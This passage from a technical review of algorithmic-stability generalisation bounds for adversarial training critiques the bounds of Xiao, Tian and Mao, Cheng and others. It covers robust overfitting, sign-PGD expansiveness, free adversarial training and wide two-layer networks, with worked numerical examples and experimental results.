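The last two terms bound the optimisation error for at least one checkpoint up to step T. Longer training reduces D²/(αT) and increases the terms proportional to T. In ordinary training, only 2L²αT/n grows, and it grows slowly because it is divided by n. In adversarial training, LηαT eventually dominates, and Xiao and colleagues take that point to be the start of robust overfitting.

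Minimising the sum over T gives the best stopping time and the value of the bound there:

T* = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n)), excess risk ≤ 2D√(Lη + 2L²/n) + L²α

With D = 1, T* is about 400 steps in the running example, or roughly one epoch, and the excess-risk bound is 0.51. Without an attack, the same formulas give about 15,800 steps, or 40 epochs, and a bound of 0.02. The formula for T* also implies that the stopping time should fall as 1/√ε, and so halve when the budget rises from 2/255 to 8/255.

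These step counts are not realistic forecasts. In the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust test error was lowest just after epoch 100. For T* to fall there with steps of 0.01, D would have to be about 98, which would make the excess-risk bound about 49. Since D and L_z are unknown for a deep network, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the stopping point with a validation set, as Rice and colleagues did.

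The theory also gives an account of stochastic weight averaging, in which the final model uses the mean of the parameters over the course of training. An update at step t enters only the checkpoints that come after it, so it contributes to a fraction (T − t + 1)/T of the average. With a fixed step size that fraction averages about one half, and the bound on the gap halves:

L(η/2 + L/n) · Σαₜ

The optimisation bound stays the same, while the gap bound in the running example falls from 49 to about 25. If averaging begins only halfway through training, updates from the first half count in full and the gap bound falls by only a quarter. The argument applies equally to ordinary training, so it gives no reason to think that averaging helps adversarial training in particular.

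The analysis explains less about a cyclic learning rate, where the step size rises linearly from zero to a peak of 2α and then falls linearly back to zero. The step sizes sum to αT over T steps, the same as for a fixed step size α, so the bound on the gap does not change. Any gain must come from needing fewer steps, which is why Xiao and colleagues call the cyclic schedule another form of early stopping.

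### What the experiments found

Xiao and colleagues trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with PGD attacks under an ℓ∞ budget. They also trained a published ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 50 more epochs. Under the usual learning-rate schedule, robust overfitting began around epoch 100 on the three smaller datasets, and it also appeared on ImageNet.

Runs with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 come closer to the theory's assumptions. On the three smaller datasets, Xiao and colleagues used budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, evidently in units of 1/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets, which is consistent with the bound. The decline was close to linear in T at a budget of 2 and looked more like √T at larger budgets. The comparison is by eye and has no error bars.

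Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, also found that the robust generalisation gap of a ResNet-18 widens as ε increases from 0 to 8/255, and that it is already large at 2/255. The losses of robust accuracy that Wei and colleagues measured stop growing beyond 8/255, while the extra term in the bound doubles between 8/255 and 16/255. Both patterns are consistent with an upper bound, so neither confirms nor refutes it.

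A more serious difficulty is that the bound grows at the wrong time. It grows with the sum of the step sizes, and under the usual schedule about 95% of that sum accumulates before the first drop in the learning rate. The robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 came after that drop, when the bound grows by only about 5%.

Xiao and colleagues suggest measuring L_z locally, at the current parameters. If the local L_z rises sharply after the drop, that could restore the match, but the explanation would then depend on the cause of that rise, which the theory does not identify. The assumptions are also doubtful for these networks, because a deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters and a ReLU network's gradient does not change smoothly with the input. Xiao and colleagues defend the smoothness assumption by citing results that very wide ReLU networks are nearly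 smooth.

### Where the bound is loose

The older bound does not depend on ε and grows only as √T, apart from a small term in T/n. The new bound is smaller early in training, when the runs have had little time to separate, and larger later. Without numerical constants, the two cross after about (L/η)² steps, which is about 250 here; with them, they cross after about 1,000 steps, in the third epoch. Over the full run, the new bound is smaller only if the budget is below about 0.9/255. At the standard budget, Xiao and colleagues' bound therefore includes the dependence on ε but is much larger than the older one.

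This trade-off is avoidable, because the weakened inequality in their proof supports a tighter bound than the one they derive from it. Let g be the size of the difference between the two gradients at a shared step. If g is at most η, convexity alone limits the increase in the *squared* distance to α²η². If g is larger, the increase is at most α²(g² − 2(g − η)²), since α ≤ 1/β. This expression is largest at g = 2η, where it equals 2α²η². After T shared steps the distance is therefore at most √2 · αη√T, and adding the steps on the differing example gives

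expected robust generalisation gap ≤ √2 · Lηα√T + 2L²αT/n

This bound depends on ε, equals the ordinary bound at ε = 0 and grows only as √T in the attack term. For the running example, the bounds compare as follows:

| Epochs | No attack | Xiao and colleagues | Older bound, without ε | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 25 | 4.0 | 0.19 |
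| 200 | 0.031 | 49 | 5.7 | 0.28 |

The last column sets L and L_z to 1 for convenience, so its values don't describe a real network. They do show that T* cannot be a property of adversarial training itself, because it changes when the proof improves. Replacing the linear bound with the combined one moves the best stopping time from 400 steps to about 3,600 and lowers the excess-risk bound at that time from 0.51 to 0.09.

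### The term that more data does not remove

In the bound of Xiao and colleagues, the term LηαT does not contain n, but it grows in proportion to n when the number of passes through the data is fixed, because T does. Doubling the training set at 200 epochs would raise the bound from 49 to about 98. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, however, additional images helped. The combined bound has a milder version of this defect, because its attack term grows as √n when the number of passes is fixed.

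No choice of step size and number of steps can bring the excess-risk bound below 2D√(Lη), however large n is. In the running example, this limit is 0.50. The older bound has no such limit, but making it small takes an impractical number of steps.

For convex losses, the floor is an artefact of the proof, because a different argument gives a bound without it. In a single pass, each example is new when training uses it, so every step is, on average, a gradient step on the robust risk. Standard optimisation theory therefore applies to that risk, without requiring smoothness. With α = D/(L√n), the averaged parameters have an expected excess robust risk of at most 2DL/√n, or about 0.009 in the running example. The result covers only one pass, so it does not rule out robust overfitting in longer training, but it shows that a convex robust loss can be learned to any accuracy with enough data.

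Xiao and colleagues support their upper bound with a lower bound of order ηα√T + LαT/n, and conclude that robust test accuracy falls at a rate between ε√T and εT. The lower bound does not establish this, because it concerns the distance between the parameters of two runs on one specially chosen pair of training sets, whereas the generalisation gap is a difference in loss averaged over random training sets. Multiplying the distance by L gives the largest possible difference in loss, and the actual difference can be much smaller.

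Xiao and colleagues take the kinked function that Bassily and colleagues used and scale its slope by η. The result is approximately smooth, but it also involves no attack, because they do not obtain it as the worst case of a smooth loss over a budget ε. It does show that the √T in the combined bound cannot be improved for approximately smooth convex losses in general.

Researchers have since tried two ways to remove the extra term. One is to replace the worst-case distance of 2ε between two perturbations with a measure of how far the attack's output moves when the parameters change. The other is to train on a smoothed version of the robust loss, its Moreau envelope.

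### Bounds that depend on the data or on a network of learners

Uniform stability considers the worst pair of training sets and the worst test point, so its constants are the same for every data distribution. Wang and colleagues use on-average stability, which averages over data drawn from the actual distribution and still bounds the expected gap. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the gradient from one example to another, and let r be the robust risk at the starting point minus the lowest attainable. For a convex robust loss, a fixed step size and at most one pass through the data, their bound is

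LηαT + (2LαT/n)(σ + √2σ + 2√(ηL)) + 4L√(αrT)/n

The attack term is unchanged, at about 31 for one pass over 50,000 examples with steps of 0.01. With σ = 0.1 and r = 1, the other terms add about 0.017, compared with 0.02 in the bound of Xiao and colleagues, so knowledge of the data improves only the part of the bound that was already small.

For non-convex losses, Wang and colleagues further improve the form of the bound by replacing β with a constant that can be smaller when the loss has little curvature at the starting point, and the maximum loss B with the expected robust risk of the trained model. Their result suggests starting from parameters with low robust risk and low curvature. But the step sizes have to be extremely small. With β = 1 and 50,000 steps, they add up to about 0.012, so if L = 1, the parameters can move at most about 0.012 during the whole run.

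Data poisoning gives a clearer reason to want a bound that depends on the data, because a uniform-stability bound is the same before and after poisoning. In a stability attack, someone alters the training images slightly so that adversarial training on them produces a model with little robustness on clean images. Wang and colleagues poisoned both the training and the test images of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 with a budget of 4/255. The more effective poisoning methods narrowed the robust generalisation gap. On CIFAR-100, stronger poisoning narrowed the gap but also lowered robust test accuracy, so a narrow gap does not indicate a good model here. Wang and colleagues give bounds containing quantities that poisoning can change, but they compare only the direction of the changes and do not compute the bounds for these networks.

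Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the convex result to K learners, each with its own N examples. At each step every learner takes an adversarial gradient step on one of its examples and then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours. Because averaging does not increase distances, the bound keeps its earlier form:

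expected robust generalisation gap ≤ 2L(L_zε + L/(KN)) · Σαₜ

Adding learners shrinks the second part of the bound and leaves the first untouched. The bound also doesn't depend on which learners are connected.

The simulations used logistic regression with ten learners, each with ten examples of 200 features, and each label was wrong with probability 0.1. Over 15 trials, the gap grew with ε and with T. It was smaller when every learner was connected to every other than when they worked alone, which the bound cannot explain. The growth with ε is weak support for the theory of kinks, because under an ℓ2 budget the robust logistic loss has its only kink at θ = 0. The growth with T would probably appear without an attack too, because a linear model with 200 features can generally fit all 100 training labels, including the wrong ones.

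### Bounds computed for a particular run

All of these bounds depend on constants such as L, β and L_z, which have to hold everywhere and are unknown for a deep network. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) avoids them by computing stability for a given dataset and training procedure. The software tracks training with intervals instead of single numbers, which produces a region guaranteed to contain every set of parameters that training could have reached with up to k examples replaced. The range of the loss over that region bounds the effect of the replacements.

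The expected gap is an average over datasets, so stability on one dataset is not enough to bound it. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore bound how quickly stability can worsen as more examples change, with a discount for datasets further from the observed one. With their default discount and 95% confidence, the extra uncertainty multiplies the bound by just under 4. The method does not assume convexity or smoothness, but the bound is finite only if the computed region is bounded.

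For ordinary training, this can give usable numbers at a modest scale. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested small networks on a synthetic dataset and MNIST, and also worked with ImageNet and classifiers trained on top of fixed language models. Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than the alternative guaranteed bounds, but they loosened as networks got deeper and training got longer, and they can become vacuous. The experiments did not include adversarial training, where the intervals would also have to cover every perturbation the attack might choose. In its present form, the method is unlikely to give a useful number for a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs against PGD, because that combines depth, long training and an attack.

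For such networks, only measurements give reliable numbers. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 was 25.0 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. With TRADES the gap was 16.1 points. They explain the smaller gap with TRADES using a version of the non-convex bound, in which penalising the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images can make the robust loss smoother. TRADES includes this penalty, unlike plain PGD training.

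One of Zhang and colleagues' own results does not fit this explanation. They also trained a network with the plain PGD loss and no penalty, but chose perturbations to change the network's output as much as possible instead of to raise its error on the true label. The gap between robust training and test accuracy was only 14.6 points, smaller than with TRADES. Robust training accuracy was about 63%, compared with 74% for plain PGD, and robust test accuracy was 48.4%, about a point lower than for plain PGD. This network and the plain PGD network were trained with the same ε and the same loss on the attacked images, so a term that depends on the attack only through ε cannot explain the difference between them.

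## How the attack used in training changes the stability bound

Models trained against different attacks with the same perturbation budget can have very different robust generalisation gaps. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attribute such differences to expansiveness, which measures how far an attack's output moves when the model's parameters change slightly. With a fixed number of training steps, their stability bound shrinks as 1/n for many attacks, but not for sign-PGD, the standard attack. They regard the sign function as an important cause of robust overfitting.

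### Expansiveness

Tian and Mao treat an attack as a rule that takes an example and the current parameters and returns a perturbed input within the budget. Training uses one attack, π, and evaluation uses a second, J, on both training data and new data. The difference between the evaluation results on training data and new data is the robust generalisation gap if J is the exact worst-case attack, and the standard generalisation gap if J leaves every input unchanged.

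The expansiveness of an attack at scale c is

q_c = sup ‖J(x; θ₁) − J(x; θ₂)‖ / ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

over all examples and all pairs of parameters more than c apart. At c = 0 this is an ordinary Lipschitz constant. A positive c keeps the ratio finite for attacks whose output jumps. In the one-weight regression, the exact attack switches from the input 0.9 to 1.1 between θ = 0.9999 and θ = 1.0001, so its output moves a thousand times as far as the parameter.

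### A bound of order 1/n

The proof again follows two runs whose training sets differ in one example. When both take a step on a shared example, their gradients differ for two reasons: the parameters differ, and the attack may return different inputs. The second difference is at most L_z·q times the distance between the runs, where q is the expansiveness of π and L_z is the rate at which the gradient in θ changes with the input, here in Euclidean distance. On average, one step therefore gives

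new distance ≤ (1 + αβ + αL_z q) · old distance + 2αL/n

Xiao and colleagues add a fixed amount proportional to ε at each shared step, even if the runs are still identical. Here the runs cannot separate until one of them meets the differing example, so the whole bound carries a factor 1/n. Tian and Mao replace α by its largest permitted value, 1/β, and obtain

expected distance ≤ (2L/(nβ)) · Σ (2 + L_z q/β)^t, summed over t = 0, …, T

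Multiplying this by L + L_x q_J gives a bound on the gap. Here L_x is the rate at which the loss changes with the input, and q_J, assumed finite at every scale, is the expansiveness of the evaluation attack.

If the loss is convex, the 2 in the sum becomes 1. If the loss is also strongly convex, with curvature at least γ, and q is below γ/(2L_z), the distance stays below 4L/(n(γ − 2L_z q)) however long training lasts. Xiao and colleagues' bound for strongly convex losses contains a term that does not shrink with more data, which this bound lacks.

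The general bound is nevertheless far too large to use. With every constant set to 1 and the expansiveness set to zero, which amounts to ordinary training, the bound for 50,000 examples is 0.66 after 13 steps and 1.3 after 14. For a loss between 0 and 1, it is therefore vacuous less than 4% of the way through the first epoch. Much of the excess comes from replacing the step size α with 1/β. With the actual step size of 0.01, the same recursion passes 1 after about 1,020 steps, or 2.6 epochs.

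The 1/n rate also requires T to be fixed. If the number of passes through the data is fixed instead, T grows with n, and the bound's exponential growth in T outweighs the factor 1/n. This happens even for convex losses, unless the training attack has zero expansiveness.

### Why the sign function breaks the condition

PGD applies some function G to the input gradient before each step. Tian and Mao show that if G changes at most a times as fast as the gradient, then K attack steps of size s have expansiveness of at most

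saL_z · (1 + m + m² + … + m^(K−1)), with m = 1 + saM

where M is the rate at which the input gradient changes with the input. Raw-gradient PGD uses the gradient as it is, so a = 1. With ten steps of 2/255 and L_z = M = 1, its expansiveness is at most 0.08. Even then, the convex recursion with α = 0.01 passes 1 after about 24 epochs.

The sign function has no finite a, because a gradient coordinate near zero can change sign after a tiny change in θ, and sign-PGD then moves that pixel value in the opposite direction. If all d coordinates flip, the outputs are 2ε√d apart, which is about 3.5 for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

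To handle such attacks, Tian and Mao split the final pairs of parameters into two cases. If the runs end more than c apart, the expansiveness at scale c limits the change in the attack. If they end closer together, the proof uses only the limit of 2ε√d. For sign-PGD and large n, their bound on the gap approaches

(1 − expected distance/B) · L_x · 2ε√d

where B is a cap on the distance between the runs. As training becomes more stable, the expected distance falls and the bound *rises*, towards 3.5 L_x. Tian and Mao interpret this as a tension between stability and the size of the attack. They grant that the true gap may still vanish.

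The constant looks like an artefact of the proof. The exact worst-case loss changes at most L times as fast as θ, even where the perturbation jumps. In the one-weight example, the input moves by 0.2, but the robust loss changes by only about 0.000004. So if the evaluation attack is exact, the gap is at most L times the expected distance, with no added constant. If sign-PGD always reaches a loss within 0.05 of the maximum, the added constant is at most 0.05. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD restarts ended at tightly clustered losses, which suggests, but does not prove, that the shortfall is usually small.

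Tian and Mao also claim that the constant would vanish if the mean squared distance between the runs fell faster than 1/n². Their proof sets c to the mean distance minus a margin. But the required margin shrinks more slowly than the mean distance can under that condition, so c is negative for large n and the argument fails.

A similar difficulty arises on the training side. The theorem evaluates the expansiveness of π at the smallest non-zero distance c between the two runs. If the two training sets differ in a pair of nearly identical examples, c can be arbitrarily small. For sign-PGD, the resulting bound on the expansiveness, 2ε√d/c, can therefore be arbitrarily large.

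### Training with softer attacks

In their experiments, Tian and Mao replaced sign(g) with tanh(kg), where g is a gradient coordinate and k (their γ) sets the steepness. The attack is smooth when k is small and approaches the sign function as k grows. With the constants above, the limit on expansiveness is about 1.1 at k = 10, 330 at k = 100 and 3 billion at k = 1,000. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at each of five values of k from 1 to 100,000, with ten attack steps and a budget of 8/255.

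The gap between training and test error narrowed as k fell, whether measured under the network's own training attack, under sign-PGD or without an attack. At k = 100,000, test error under the training attack began to rise after the first drop in the learning rate, as in ordinary robust overfitting, but at k = 10 it did not. The gaps also stayed small throughout training with raw-gradient PGD. The trend with k was similar on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

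The softer attacks produced less robust networks, which remained vulnerable to sign-PGD even on their training images. The gap between their training and test error under sign-PGD was small because both errors were high.

Tian and Mao also varied the norm used to limit each step of the attack. Sign-PGD takes the step that most increases a linear approximation of the loss, subject to a limit on the change to any one coordinate. Limiting the step's ℓp norm gives a family of attacks, in which p = ∞ is sign-PGD, p = 2 follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and p = 1 changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. All of them project onto the same ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the attacks with p ≥ 1.3 left gaps above 30 percentage points. Test error rose late in training at p = 2 and p = 6, whereas p = 1 generalised well. Sign-PGD was again the strongest attack.

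In these results, the gap depends on the choice of attack even when ε is fixed. Tian and Mao show that the loss has the same constant η under any attack within the budget, so Xiao and colleagues' bound is the same for all of these attacks and cannot explain the dependence.

But the experiments do not isolate the effect of expansiveness, because the less expansive attacks are also weaker. If L_x = 1, ten raw-gradient steps of 2/255 move an image by at most 0.08 in Euclidean distance, while sign-PGD can move it by ε√d, or about 1.7. At p = 1, ten steps change at most ten of the 3,072 pixel values. Training with these weaker attacks is close to adversarial training with a much smaller budget, which is already known to narrow the gap. A weaker attack would also explain the lower standard test error at small k, from which Tian and Mao infer that the usual loss of clean accuracy may be a side effect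 of sign-PGD.

Tian and Mao's explanation for the trend with p has a further problem. They prove that the function applied to the gradient must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/(r·d^(1/p)) on gradients whose coordinates all have size at least r. This lower bound rises by a factor of 3,072 between p = 1 and p = ∞. But expansiveness depends on the constant times the step size, and they made the steps at p = 1 about 1,100 times as long as those of sign-PGD (p = ∞) to keep the volume of the allowed steps equal, so the product rises by a factor of only about 2.7.

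Tian and Mao acknowledge that upper bounds may not be enough to explain poor generalisation, and they rely on the experiments to support their claim that their own bounds may explain robust overfitting. A more convincing test would compare attacks that differ in expansiveness but reach the same loss on the same models.

### How the attack changes during training

A single expansiveness constant cannot explain when robust overfitting begins. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the joint paper, reports an experiment on this timing. Tian saved checkpoints during adversarial training and perturbed the training and test images with an attack on each checkpoint. Tian then trained a new network on the perturbed training images, with no further attack.

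On CIFAR-10, the fresh network's error on the perturbed test images was 3.6% for the checkpoint at epoch 80 and 27.7% for the one at epoch 120. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49%. The perturbed data had evidently become harder to learn from, even for a network that was not used to produce them. Robust overfitting began over the same interval. On MNIST, neither the rise in error nor robust overfitting appeared.

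Tian links the rise to local dispersion, a measure of how much the perturbation varies between nearby inputs. Dispersion also increased during training, but the thesis does not explain why. It also leaves open how dispersion relates to expansiveness, which concerns changes in the parameters.

The thesis adds a trade-off in the number of attack steps: more steps bring PGD closer to the worst case but raise the upper bound on its expansiveness. The lemma for the first effect has a term that does not shrink with more steps. It also assumes that the input gradient is zero at the worst perturbation. This assumption fails in linear regression, where the worst perturbation lies on the edge of the budget. In practice, the effect of adding steps seems to level off quickly. Tian and Mao found robust overfitting with only three attack steps. In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*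 (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024), going from seven steps to ten barely changed the gap on CIFAR-10, from 51.9 to 51.4 percentage points.

### Accurate attacks and steady attacks

Two earlier results seem to favour stronger attacks. Xing and colleagues add a term to their bound for the attack's distance Δ from an exact worst-case perturbation. Xiao and colleagues replace ε with ε + Δ in a corollary and conclude that training with weak attacks gives worse robust generalisation. Tian and Mao, however, found narrower generalisation gaps with weaker attacks, even when they measured the gaps with sign-PGD.

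Δ measures how accurate an attack is at one setting of the parameters, while expansiveness measures how much its output differs between two settings. An attack that never changes an image has zero expansiveness, but its output can be ε away from the worst case. The exact attack has Δ = 0, but its expansiveness is unbounded wherever a small change in the parameters makes its output jump.

Xiao and colleagues' original bound already covers inexact attacks without the extra term. On a shared example, the two runs would not move apart if both used the same perturbed input. If one run instead uses its own perturbed input, its gradient changes by at most 2L_zε, however inaccurate the attack. Since Δ can't exceed 2ε, the corollary's extra term can at most triple the part of the bound that depends on ε.

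The results are compatible because the corollaries give only upper bounds. The accuracy of the attack matters more for the robust risk than for the generalisation gap, since a network trained on a weak attack may have a small gap and still be easy to attack successfully.

### Updating the model and the perturbation together

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019 to save computation, updates the weights and the attack together, whereas standard adversarial training completes an attack before each weight update. For each batch of images, it starts from a new random perturbation and takes m steps. Each step computes the gradients with respect to the weights and the input in a single backward pass, then uses them to update both the weights and the perturbation.

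*Train simultaneously, generalize better* had suggested that simultaneous updates can improve stability in general min-max problems. Cheng and colleagues examined whether this holds for adversarial training without assuming that the loss is convex in the weights or concave in the perturbation. For losses between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 budget and step sizes that fall as c/t, their bounds on the gap are of order

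(T/n)^(βc/(βc+1)) for ordinary adversarial training, and T^(λ/(λ+1))/n for the free version

with λ = βc · (1 + βc/m + sβ/g)^(m−1). Here s is the length of an attack step and g is a floor below which the norm of the input gradient never falls. For T proportional to n, the first bound does not shrink with more data, while the second does.

The better rate comes from the floor on the gradient's norm. The attack scales the gradient to a fixed length, and if the gradient is never close to zero, the scaled gradient cannot change abruptly. The attack then has what Tian and Mao call bounded expansiveness. For ordinary adversarial training, Cheng and colleagues instead allow the perturbations in the two runs to differ by 2ε at every step. They also prove a bound for "fast" training, which completes a one-step attack before updating the weights. This bound has the same form as the one for free training,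 so the better rate does not require updating the weights and the perturbation simultaneously.

In their CIFAR experiments, the norm of the input gradient stayed above a floor of order 0.001. With that floor, m = 4, an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 and the other constants set to 1, λ is more than ten million. The bound for free training is then almost exactly the number of passes through the data, which is 50 when the run makes as many weight updates as 200 ordinary epochs. The corresponding bound for ordinary adversarial training is about 28. Both bounds are vacuous, and the one for free training is larger, although the asymptotic rates suggest it should be smaller.

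The measured gaps are indeed smaller for the free method. Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. They ran the free method for 200/m epochs so that the number of weight updates matched. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-10, gap | Tiny-ImageNet, gap |
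|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 95.1 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 86.1 |
| Fast, 1 step | 81.4 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 86.5 |
| Free, m = 2 | 37.9 | 28.2 | 9.7 | 86.9 |
| Free, m = 4 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 17.4 | 85.3 |
| Free, m = 6 | 58.8 | 47.2 | 11.6 | 81.8 |
| Free, m = 8 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 7.4 | 44.5 |
| Free, m = 10 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 5.8 | 22.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy narrows mostly because the network fits the training images less well. The gap is 34 points smaller with the free method at m = 4 than with ten-step PGD, because training accuracy is 31.4 points lower and test accuracy is 2.6 points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet the gap hardly changes until m = 8, the first setting at which the network no longer fits nearly all the attacked training images.

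The free networks also did better against attacks that do not use the network's gradients, and against adversarial examples made for other networks, so their gain in test accuracy does not appear to come from hiding gradients from the attacker. When Cheng and colleagues trained on subsets of 10,000 to 50,000 images with a fixed number of steps, the gap fell faster as n grew under free training, as their bounds predict. Applying the same idea to TRADES on CIFAR-10 reduced the gap from 35.3 to 11.4 points over five runs, but robust test accuracy fell from 50.4% to 49.8%.

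All of these figures were measured at the end of training, when ordinary adversarial training has already overfitted. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues got about 53% robust test accuracy from plain PGD training of a similar network. The set-ups are not identical, but the comparison suggests that much of the free method's advantage in test accuracy could come from avoiding the decline late in training.

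## Two-layer networks: early stopping and a smoothed training loss

For non-convex losses, the stability bounds so far either grow exponentially with training time or require steps so small that the parameters hardly move. If a network has only one hidden layer and that layer is wide enough, the robust training loss is almost convex, so two runs separate about as slowly as they would on a convex loss with kinks. Training on a smoothed version of the loss removes the part of the bound that comes from the kinks.

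### Distance between weights in a wide network

In a wide network, the distance between two runs' parameters, multiplied by L, can greatly overstate how much the two models differ. Take a network with m hidden units,

f(x; θ) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x)

where φ is the activation function and each output weight aⱼ is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. Training changes only the hidden weights w₁, …, wₘ, which together make up θ. Swapping two units with the same output weight changes θ but not the function. Random movements also tend to cancel. If φ changes no faster than its input, moving θ by a distance r can change the output by as much as r‖x‖, but a move of that length in a random direction typically changes it by at most about r‖x‖/√(md). With 10,000 hidden units and CIFAR-10 images, that is about 5,500 times less.

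Xing and colleagues concluded that a simple bound on parameter distance is not useful for neural networks, and bounded the difference in loss directly. Their theorem covers two-layer regression networks in the lazy regime, where the weights of a very wide network barely move and the network behaves like a fixed kernel. Training uses full-batch gradient descent with their noise injection. With L left out, the expected difference in robust loss between the two runs is of order

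(√p + 1/√n) · α√T + (1/n + p) · αT

plus a remainder that vanishes as the network widens. As before, p is the probability that the noise leaves the weights and the input too close to a kink.

This bound is the same as their bound for linear models with an exact attack. The hidden weights start very close to zero, where a smooth φ is nearly a straight line, so the network computes almost a linear function of its input. The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs and labels that are a linear function of the input plus noise. The number of examples must be much larger than d², but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and its d² is about 9.4 million. The step sizes can add up to at most log log n, which is about 2.4 for 50,000 examples. A step size of α = 0.01 therefore allows about 240 steps, and the required width grows exponentially with the number of steps.

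### Why width makes the loss nearly convex

In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024) return to parameter distance and make it work for the same kind of network. They study classification with labels of +1 and −1 and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f)). They assume that the slope of φ is at most 1 in absolute value and changes at most H times as fast as φ's input, and that all inputs, including attacked ones, have length at most C. The attacker may use any set of perturbations that respects this limit. The initial weights may be random, close to zero or taken from a pre-trained network.

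Parameter distance is usable because output weights of size 1/√m keep the Lipschitz constant of the loss at C, however wide the network is. Width also limits how far the loss can depart from convexity. Each hidden unit contributes aⱼφ(wⱼ·x) to the output, and the curvature of this term in wⱼ is at most HC²/√m. The hidden weights of different units do not interact, since the output simply adds the units up, so the curvature of the whole network is also at most HC²/√m in any direction. The logistic loss is convex in the output and has a slope of at most 1. The loss can therefore curve downwards at a rate of at most

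l = HC²/√m

The loss is weakly convex, meaning that adding (l/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex. The worst-case loss is also weakly convex, because the sum is convex for every fixed perturbation and a maximum of convex functions is convex. With H = C = 1 and 10,000 hidden units, l is only 0.01.

On a convex loss, the gradients at two points never push the points apart to first order. On a weakly convex loss they can, but each step multiplies the squared distance between two runs by at most about 1 + 2αl. Over T steps this compounds to at most exp(2HC²αT/√m), which stays below e² if

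m ≥ H²C⁴α²(T + 1)²

This is the width that Zhang and colleagues require. If the network is narrower, their proof allows exponential growth.

The argument requires a single trained layer and a smooth activation. In a deeper network, the weights of different layers multiply one another, and the curvature no longer splits into small separate pieces. A ReLU unit with a negative output weight has a downward kink, and adding a parabola cannot make it convex. A smooth substitute for ReLU works, but a sharper one requires a wider network. The softplus function ln(1 + e^(kz))/k has H = k/4, so at k = 100 the required width is 625 times what it would be at H = 1.

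### The stability bound

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attack always finds a loss within some amount ρ of the highest possible value. For two training sets that differ in one example, full-batch gradient descent then gives

‖θ_T − θ′_T‖² ≤ K · [4C²α²(T + 1) + 4C²α²(T + 1)²/n² + 4ρα(T + 1)]

with K = exp(1 + 2HC²αT/√m), which is at most e³, or about 20. The first term comes from the kinks, the second from the differing example and the third from the attack's error. Taking square roots, the distance is of order

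Cα√T + CαT/n + √(ραT)

For an exact attack, this is the rate that Xing and colleagues proved for convex losses. It therefore has the same weakness, a term in α√T that more data does not reduce.

The condition on the attack is weaker than the one in Xing and colleagues' corollary, which required the perturbation itself to be close to an exact one. An attack that finds a different perturbation with the same loss now counts as perfect. The error term matches the kink term when ρ = C²α, so smaller steps require a more accurate attack.

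The perturbation budget ε affects the bound only through C. If clean images have length at most 1 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.1, C is 1.1 and C² rises by 21%. But the kink term remains even as ε falls to zero, as in the older bound for convex losses. Zhang and colleagues recover the smaller bound for ordinary training, which is of order CαT/n, only by redoing the analysis without an attack.

This derivation does not depend on where the data came from. The limits on the gradient and downward curvature hold for every example of length at most C, whatever its label, and so for any pair of training sets made up of such examples. Earlier guarantees for adversarially trained networks, including a benign-overfitting result by Wang, Zhang and Arora, needed assumptions about the data, such as that a linear classifier can separate it except for noise.

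### From the bound to a low robust risk

The assumption about the data returns in another form when the aim is a low risk. The logistic loss has a slope no larger than the loss itself, so on an example that the model already classifies confidently, a change in the parameters has little effect. Zhang and colleagues use this to turn stability into a ratio. If s is C times the bound on the distance, and s is below 1, then

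expected robust risk ≤ expected robust training loss / (1 − s)

The generalisation gap is therefore small when the training loss is small. To bound the training loss, they compare training with any fixed set of weights θ*, which gives, for the best checkpoint up to step T,

robust risk ≤ [robust risk of θ* + 2‖θ* − θ₀‖²/(αT) + C²α/2 + ρ] / (1 − s)

where θ₀ is the starting point. If many labels are wrong, or if no robust network lies near θ₀, the right-hand side is large and the theorem promises nothing useful about the risk, even though the runs are stable.

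For a given width, the near-convexity argument holds for only about √m/(HC²α) steps, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a form of early stopping. This interpretation is a weak explanation of robust overfitting, because the proof failing beyond that point does not show that the risk starts to rise there. The interpretation also implies that a wider network can train for longer, but Rice and colleagues found that the final model was clearly worse than the best checkpoint at every width they tried. The bound also gives a separate reason to stop early, because longer training shrinks the distance term 2‖θ* − θ₀‖²/(αT) but increases s. The same trade-off produced the stopping time T* for convex losses.

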